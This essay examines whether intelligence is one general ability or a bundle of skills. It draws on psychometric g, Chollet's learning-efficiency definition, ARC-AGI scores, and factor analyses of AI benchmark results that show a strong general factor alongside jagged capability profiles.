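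Brain damage sometimes ruins one ability, such as vocabulary, and leaves another, such as mental rotation, intact. This could not happen if people used a single general ability for both. Kovacs and Conway regard this as strong evidence against a single ability, and Thomson's critics used the same fact to argue against random bonds. It is less of a problem for those who think of *g* as a property of the whole brain, such as the speed of its signals. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, denied that it was a mental process.

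The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, was uneven across tests. On some tests of abstract reasoning, scores rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while on vocabulary and mental arithmetic they rose by 2 or 3 points in half a century. Whatever caused the gains, this suggests that one ability can improve a lot while another barely changes, even though people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

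So the evidence is fairly unkind to the idea of one all-purpose mental ability and leaves several other explanations standing. Most of those are compatible with the bundle view, because they describe minds with many separate parts. The bundle view does have to give up any suggestion that the scores are independent. For people, at least, a few entries on the list tell you a good deal about the rest. This need not carry over to machines, which don't have human childhoods or human brains. (Krakauer finds positive correlations among AI models' benchmark scores too, but they could have quite different causes.)

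### How general is one agent?

A general factor, or *g*, describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Similarly, if everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no general factor, however capable everyone was. The fact that people who beat John at vocabulary will probably beat him at mental rotation therefore doesn't imply that John uses the same ability for both.

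*g* also does not show that humans can do a wide range of things. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the term a misnomer for this reason. Human abilities correlate, but people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated computer program would do. A species could have a very strong general factor and still be able to do only six things.

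One can define generality for a single agent instead, by asking whether it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. This requires a scale of difficulty, say from 0 to 10. Plot the share of tasks that the agent solves at each level. The area under the curve is its *capability*, Ψ. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, then its *spread* is

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

and its generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread means a more general agent. Here are three agents with the same capability.

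| Agent | Solves | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Agent A is as general as possible. If it can solve a task, it can also solve every easier one, so its users know what they can rely on it for. A system that is superhuman at some tasks but fails at some that a child can do looks more like B or C. An assistant that could do only simple tasks, but all of them, would also be perfectly general, though not very intelligent.

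The measure captures things that *g* does not. When 496 people attempted a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in their results, yet some of them were highly general. When 48 people and a dozen simple programs tried to complete series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. These two programs solved hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy series of other kinds.

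However, a system's measured generality depends on the scale of difficulty. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. In a comparison of 419 programs that sort irises into species, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program ranked as the most general. A milder form of the weighting problem therefore remains. Researchers don't have to decide how much translation counts relative to bookkeeping, but they still have to decide which translation is as hard as which set of accounts.

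### One algorithm or many?

Neither *g* nor this measure of generality explains how an agent manages to do many things. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, another LessWrong post, describes two possibilities. General intelligence is compact if a single method, not made up of narrower ones, works efficiently on most real problems. Otherwise, it is an ensemble of many narrow methods, each good for its own kind of problem.

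If intelligence is compact, an improvement to the central method makes a system better at forecasting the weather, prices and elections, and machines would probably overtake people at many tasks within a short time. If it is an ensemble, progress in forecasting the weather does little for forecasting elections, and machines would overtake people one field at a time, perhaps with long gaps. The post concludes that AI progress would then be considerably slower, and that strongly superhuman intelligence might never be worth the cost of building it. One commenter asked why an AI that can run in parallel shouldn't learn all the fields. That seems a good reply, because a large collection of superhuman skills is still superhuman. Such a machine would be more expensive under the ensemble view, but still possible.

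Evidence from the human brain supports both sides. Damage to one small region can leave people able to recognise objects but not to tell faces apart, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* takes this as a sign that even face recognition isn't fully general. But in people who are born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. A commenter on the post also pointed out that people become chemical engineers and programmers, although evolution never produced specialists in either.

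A reader of the post on compactness suggested using three categories instead of two: a mind could use one process for everything, have a fixed set of special processes, or have a general process that builds special ones as needed. People seem closest to the third, with some fixed processes as well. Someone learning chess learns about particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help at Go, but the same brain can learn either game. The post's author replied that this was roughly what "ensemble" had meant, and that improving the general process mostly means learning new fields faster, not getting better at all the old ones at once.

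The bitter lesson fits this picture well. OpenAI enlarged a general learner, and much of what the learner acquired may be quite specific. In that case, a list of current skills shows what the learner has acquired so far, and two systems with identical lists could differ enormously in how quickly they would master the next task.

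## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks

On the learning view, intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks. A system with few skills can be more intelligent than one with many if it learned its skills faster and with less help. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing when it celebrated machines for beating people at chess, Go and video games.

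### Buying a skill

Chollet objects that developers can reach whatever level of skill they like at any task they know about in advance. They can build the knowledge in, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or supply more training data. Chollet describes a program that is little more than a table of past situations, each paired with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the closest match and copies the response. The program hardly generalises, yet with unlimited data it could master any video game. Legg and Hutter wouldn't object to this program, or to Block's imaginary conversation machine, but Chollet cares more about how a system gets its results than about the results themselves.

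A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in people, and Chollet thinks we are right to. Nobody is born knowing chess, so strong human players must have learned it, with abilities they could have used to learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of puzzle and writes the method down as a program, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, not the program.

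This is a good argument against inferring other abilities from one skill. It doesn't show that the skill is unimportant, and Chollet accepts that performance is a good measure when the task is all one wants done. A patient who needs a correct diagnosis has no reason to mind that the machine was trained on a hundred million scans. Claim (a), that for each task some system beats the best human, can therefore come true even if every system gets its skill this way.

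### The parts of Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over all the tasks in the scope.

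The scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet thinks every intelligence, including ours, has a limited scope. For example, people can look at a map with a few cities and find a nearly shortest route through all of them, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest city. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would count only tasks that matter to people. He would also give each task a value, which he acknowledges is subjective.

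Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it practices. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely counts against it. Experience is the useful information that practice offers and the system has not yet absorbed. If a quick learner gets the point after ten rounds and a slow one needs a hundred, only the first ten rounds count against the quick learner, while all hundred count against the slow one.

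The difficulty of generalising is how much of the solution is missing from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. In Chollet's illustration, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. The practice examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The simplest rule that fits them is that numbers above zero are true, but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

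Here are three systems with invented figures for the same task, ignoring its value.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty of generalising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Built-in expert | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both learners start with a fifth of the knowledge they need. The quick one learns the rest the first time it comes up, while the slow one needs many repetitions. The built-in expert scores zero, however well it performs, because its makers left it nothing to learn.

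Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, like the K in the Legg-Hutter score, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. He hopes for workable approximations. His definition also attaches values to tasks, which raises the weighting problem again.

According to Chollet, a fair way to compare the intelligence of two systems is to set a level of skill, such as that of a human expert, and see which system reaches it with less knowledge and practice. How far a machine eventually exceeds that level is irrelevant. He sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the limit, so a machine could still be more intelligent than any person, but it would have to learn more efficiently.

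*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That seems right, since an elderly judge may learn new software far more slowly than a teenager and still give the wiser ruling, and it would be odd to describe the judge's intelligence without mentioning that wisdom. Chollet claims only that his definition would point AI research in a better direction, not that it is the one true definition.

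### What the ARC-AGI tests show

Chollet put the idea into practice with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and the organisers keep some secret so that AI systems and their developers can't prepare for them. To be fair to both people and machines, the puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers more or less inborn, such as the persistence of objects, counting and simple geometry.

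These tests have since become a series, and scores have risen very fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent on the secret puzzles of the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. Players have to find out how each game works and what counts as winning, then use what they learned on harder levels. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the series, launched it in March 2026, when humans scored 100 per cent and the leading AI models scored 0.26 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra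 on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning, and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with this second set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The standard set-up treats all companies' models alike, but the other seems fairer for comparisons with people, who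 don't forget their reasoning after every move.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, since each action is a bit of experience. The result isn't superhuman in the strict sense, because the comparison is with the median tester and not the best one. The comparison also excludes cost. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, for games that ARC Prize describes as easy and even fun for humans.

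It is less clear whether these models are intelligent by Chollet's definition. Counting actions covers experience within a game, but the formula also divides by prior knowledge, and the models have already been trained on enormous amounts of text and code. Chollet writes in his paper that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. Only relevant knowledge counts against a model, though, and a secret game with its own rules limits how much of its knowledge is relevant. But developers can train models on large numbers of artificial puzzles of the same general kind, and the scores don't show how much this helps.

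Systems that learn from very little data do much worse. Vakde's blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained for an hour and a half on only ARC's own puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Excluding language models and the use of artificial puzzles, Vakde considers the test far from beaten as a measure of how much a system can learn from few examples.

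The results also blur Chollet's distinction between a learner and its product. In 2019 he gave a training algorithm as an example of an intelligent system and the finished network as an example of what it produces. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training its network on the test games. Its agents guess a game's rules, test the guesses with a few moves, and write down which ones passed and which failed, so the finished network does the learning with the help of these notes. If training can produce a network that learns unfamiliar games, then the skills that developers can give a system through training data include at least some skill at learning.

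### Ngo's two approaches

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two approaches to building a machine that can do most of what people do. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but had to be adapted to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them, because of what it has learned elsewhere.

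Ngo expects the second approach to matter most for work that offers little training data. A Go program can learn from millions of games against itself, but nobody can run a company for ten years a million times to find out which decisions work. An AI chief executive would therefore have to rely largely on what it had learned from other tasks. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, he connects this with the difference between narrow and general intelligence. A system with a narrow job can memorise many rules of thumb, but one that has little data, many kinds of task or very long projects needs something "able to get more out of less".

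If this view is right, task-by-task training could produce superhuman chess players and superhuman readers of X-rays, but stall at work that generates few examples. However, people face the same shortage. No chief executive has practised on ten thousand companies, so even the best human at the job is mostly generalising from other experience. A machine that generalised better than people do, even if imperfectly, would be superhuman at such work.

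The two approaches are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Developers now train one model on a huge variety of tasks, so a task that is new to the model may resemble dozens it has seen. How much the model is generalising then depends on how different the new task is from those, which Chollet's difficulty term is meant to measure.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, also emphasize learning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but they drop the word "general". They argue that people feel their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who is bad at chess compared with the best computers. We call him good only because other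 humans are worse. Evolution made people good at what survival required and quick to learn things within that range.

The paper therefore wants AI research to replace AGI as its goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that they can't do. The proposed measure is the speed with which it acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues dislike checklists of abilities for much the same reason as critics of the bundle view, namely that the list never ends. (They also argue that specialised systems will outperform generalists, which is a separate matter.)

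Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view of human intelligence in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk made the same objection. The Legg-Hutter score measures universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk claim instead that the brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

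Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two, because they think humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side makes a strong case. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, given the right program, so being general in the Turing-machine sense doesn't distinguish people from laptops. But every physical system, including any adaptable AI that LeCun and his colleagues might build, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. And the Carlsen example is about how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. Someone who has learned chess, Portuguese and plumbing has fairly general abilities in the ordinary sense, even if machines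 are better at all three.

The proposal to measure learning speed is more useful, though it departs from Chollet further than the paper suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition the most similar to theirs and mention two disagreements, over the word "general" and his use of humans as the benchmark. A third difference seems more important. Chollet's formula penalises prior knowledge, but a test of speed rewards it, because a system that already half knows a task will master it sooner. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to absorb a lot of background knowledge so that it can adapt quickly. This is sensible engineering, but it means that developers can increase a system's speed by training it on more data, just as they can increase its skill.

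Comparing how fast systems learn also requires choosing a target score. Suppose one system reaches 60 out of 100 within an hour and never improves, while another takes a month to reach 95. The first is probably faster to 60, but it never reaches 90. Somebody also has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues include those that have "utility" and leave others to define the term, so their measure still has the problem of an endless list of tasks.

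### Is learning just another task?

The bundle theorist can reply to the learning view that learning a new task is itself a task. It has a standard, such as how well someone performs after an hour of practice, so it can go on the list beside translation and bookkeeping. Chollet anticipated this reply, writing that no skill demonstrates intelligence unless the task is "actually a meta-task" that involves acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a meta-task, and models get a score on it as they do on any other test. The Legg-Hutter score also rewards learning.

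A bundle theorist could go further and deny that learning is one ability. Learning a language, a dance and the rules of a strange game may have little in common. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, before it got its 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The set-up partly explains the low score, but the gap between the two results is still surprising if one learning ability underlies everything a model does. Frieder also found no single component that explained the game-playing agents' success, which depended on many separate design and training choices.

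So the reply works, but it implies that learning is unlike the other entries on the list. A better score at learning can change hundreds of other scores over the following year, while a better score at translation changes only that entry. An equally weighted average of a thousand tasks gives learning no more weight than translation, so it would be foolish to rely on one when choosing a system for a long project.

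Learning new tasks is also unusually hard to keep on the list. An unfamiliar game no longer tests learning once developers have trained systems on games like it, whereas a system that has practised translation for years is still translating. This is why ARC Prize keeps games secret and keeps replacing its tests. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas. The bundle theorist therefore needs at least one entry that doesn't name a particular task, which is awkward for a view that defines intelligence by naming tasks.

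The reply also leaves unexplained where the other scores come from. From a list of scores, we can see that a system is good at law and bad at bookkeeping, but not whether it is bad at bookkeeping because nobody has shown it any accounts or because it has seen thousands and still gets them wrong. This difference matters a great deal for a system that might learn bookkeeping within days, though it hardly matters for Deep Blue, which was never going to learn another task.

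If learning is a task, the original inference applies to it too, and a machine could probably learn better than any human. Engineers would then not have to build each superhuman skill separately, because the machine could learn many of them by itself. It still might not become superhuman at everything, since even a very fast learner needs something to learn from.

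## Whether AI systems' abilities rise together

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but machines may not be like this. A pocket calculator is superb at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Large language models can take hundreds of different tests, so researchers can now check whether models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as Spearman did with schoolboys.

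### Models as test-takers

Researchers use almost the same method for AI systems, with models in place of the boys and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or jobs with an agreed way of marking) in place of school subjects. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then check whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. As with people, the correlations describe differences between test-takers and don't show how any one of them works.

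Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other areas, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation across categories is close to the 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT. Some of the individual correlations are based on only five models, and two random rankings of five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. The medians are more reliable because they summarise many pairs of benchmarks.

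Agreement of this kind led Epoch AI to combine the scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 30 points above it should score 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates the values of C, D and α together from the published scores, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

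The formula allows each model only one C, so it would predict scores badly if a model's abilities were largely unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that predicted and actual scores match very closely across 39 benchmarks. However, Epoch AI warns that the index may give a highly specialised model a low value even if the model is very capable in its own field. "Difficulty" here also means difficulty for other AI models, so a task that every child can do counts as hard if most models fail at it.

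### One large factor

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) looked for a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. No second factor passed parallel analysis, a check that keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape.

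Krakauer's figure of 90 per cent came from 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used newer data and a wider range of tests, including some that imitate paid professional work. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons, so the same model can appear more than once. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models across six domains.

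These shares are much larger than the 40 to 50 per cent typical for people, but this may not mean that machines have more general intelligence than we do. Studies of AI often pool models released years apart, which can inflate the share, just as testing young children together with adults would. Spearman adjusted the boys' results for age because older boys do better at everything.

Four invented models show how much this can matter.

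| Model | Year | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| Q | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| R | 2026 | 70 | 90 |
| S | 2026 | 90 | 70 |

Coding and translation scores correlate at 0.72 across the four models, but only because the later models are better at both. Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower translation score.

To remove the effect of progress over time, researchers estimate the trend in scores on each benchmark and keep only how far each model is above or below it. When Krakauer did this, the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. In Zhu's analysis, the general factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.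 Progress over time therefore seems to explain some of the general factor, but not all of it.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80 per cent among those released over the next six months. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it accounted for only 64 per cent. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which helps more with competition maths than with recalling facts.)

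The last figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and the two earlier groups had eight and seven. By then the best models were also getting close to full marks on some of these tests, which could explain the drop. Once every model scores above 90 per cent, the remaining differences are partly luck, which doesn't correlate across tests. The large component Zhu found on newer, harder benchmarks also makes a lasting collapse less likely. But Zhu's data date from 6 July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the other models that later did well on ARC-AGI-3.

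### What else could line the scores up

Models differ greatly in size as well as age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in ordinary analyses often just reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. According to Zhu, Kearns found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, similarly found that the general factor among more than 4,000 openly available models rose steadily with the number of parameters, while several abilities specific to one benchmark barely changed.

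This is a good reason not to treat the factor as a pure measure of ability, but it is a weak objection to the general capacity view. If psychologists found that brain size explained most of *g*, they would think they had found its cause, not that *g* didn't exist. Developers can change an AI model's size, and increasing it improves many scores at once. Like the bitter lesson, though, this doesn't show whether the model ends up with one central ability or many separate skills.

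Krakauer mentions shared training data as another possible cause, since nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Sharing data would, by itself, make models more similar, and if they were all alike there would be no differences to correlate. But data can produce a general factor if some developers have more or better text on every subject. A cleaner copy of the web would help a model with law, biology and programming, even if the model learned each subject separately.

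Scores may also rise together because the tests are too similar. Most benchmarks ask written questions with definite right answers, so a model that misreads instructions will lose marks on nearly all of them. Thomson explained human test scores in the same way, by overlapping demands rather than a single ability. One way to check is to use very different tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends beyond the usual benchmarks. But when the abstract patterns were shown as pictures, scores on them correlated with the benchmarks at only 0.09.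 Ten models are too few to make either figure precise, though it looks as if only some abilities rise together.

### Claudiness and the other small factors

Developers might also be raising all the scores together on purpose. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

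Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence that the link between AI systems' abilities is contingent. After it removed the general component, the largest remaining pattern was that models good at operating computers and completing long office tasks tended to be poor at understanding video and at the hardest maths. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

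The pattern is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI gives it little weight. Epoch AI's later comparison, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), shows that Claude's advantage in software has lasted, while its weakness in maths may be shrinking. Two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had maths scores within a point of their general index. Anthropic may have put more work into maths, or other improvements may eventually have helped. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence for the contingent world. If improving one ability improved all the others, developers would have less reason to pay for data from each industry separately.

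Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight, including ones they labelled "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and finds that two numbers per model largely determine all its scores.

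Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that accounted for more variation than a single average task does. This rule is generous, since random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen such factors. Their eight skills are probably not just noise, because a similar structure appeared when the researchers changed the tasks and the models. But the analysis is only weak evidence that there are eight skills rather than four.

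There is probably something beyond the general factor, but it adds little to predictions of a model's missing score. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, the average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which did worse overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

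A general score is good at separating strong models from weak ones but much worse at picking the best. When Hardy and colleagues recalculated a leaderboard after estimating the general factor and allowing for noise, about 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1 per cent did. Models with similar overall ratings can also have different abilities. Maimon and colleagues compared two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that their strengths and weaknesses were quite different.

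Some of these studies also suggest that improving one ability can harm another. Hardy and colleagues found that the kind of training that makes models follow instructions better was associated with lower scores on a test of "soft reasoning", after controlling for general ability. The improvement in following instructions was very consistent, while the loss in reasoning was less so. Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is weaker than it looks. After the general component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the general component gave almost equal weight to each benchmark, so removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be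 about −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete.

### How a strong general factor can coexist with a jagged profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model "jagged" if it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at tasks most people find simple. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. The image of a jagged edge was in use by 2023. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment from that year in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

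Models with such uneven abilities can still have a strong general factor, because correlations compare models with one another, whereas a jagged profile usually comes from comparing a model with people. Here are three invented models and the best human scores on the same tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 50 |
| Model Y | 40 | 70 |
| Model Z | 60 | 90 |
| **Best human** | **80** | **60** |

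The models' scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated, since each model scores exactly 30 points more on Task 2. Yet Z is 20 points below the best human on Task 1 and 30 points above on Task 2. If we added 30 points to every model's Task 1 score, the correlation would still be perfect, but Z would be superhuman at both tasks. So we can't tell from the correlation between models' scores, however high, whether one system could beat the best human at every task. The correlation does suggest that a model better than Z at Task 2 would also be better at Task 1, which makes improvement on Task 1 likely.

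*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. The profiles have broadly the same shape and differ mainly in overall level. Language, social understanding, and knowledge of facts and meanings are among the strongest abilities, while planning and keeping track of objects are among the weakest. A human profile would have a different shape. Most people find the coloured-grid puzzles of the first ARC test easy and would do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, but many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single index could rank both people and those models correctly on both tests.

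Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people more closely, though with only eleven people on two of the tests and nine on part of the third. In the search for hidden tokens, people's main problem was memory. They scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version when the boxes were shown as images. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one image condition and 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that added no new information. Of ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the versions of the tests where people also scored lower.

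This helps answer the earlier question of what an AI's odd failures reveal. If every model is bad at reading clocks, we learn almost nothing about how one model compares with the others by seeing it misread a clock. A mistake that similar models rarely make is more informative, because it suggests that the model making it is weaker in general.

### Why the profiles are uneven

One explanation for uneven abilities is that developers put more effort into some than others. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training mathematically as a limited amount of change to a network. Using more of that change for one ability leaves less for the rest, unless the abilities overlap enough that improving one also helps another. The theory therefore allows for both a general factor, where abilities overlap, and a jagged profile, where they don't.

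Developers have put disproportionate effort into tasks that a computer can mark. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easy to set up for programming because a computer can check whether a program runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check as it has in maths and programming. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. That difference may not hold for all tasks, because benchmarks also favour those with answers that are easy to check.

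*Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) offers a different explanation, attributing jagged profiles to specific missing abilities, including metacognition, which means monitoring and correcting one's own work. Without metacognition, a machine can be more accurate than a person at each step but less likely to get the whole job right. For example, a machine that gets 99 per cent of steps right but never notices a mistake has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error. A person who gets only 95 per cent of steps right, but catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, has a 61 per cent chance of finishing the same hundred steps with no errors left.

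The paper also lists cognitive flexibility, the ability to change approach when circumstances change, among the missing abilities, but the evidence that models lack it is mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did best on the card-sorting test, which psychologists use to measure cognitive flexibility, and that several models reached the human range.

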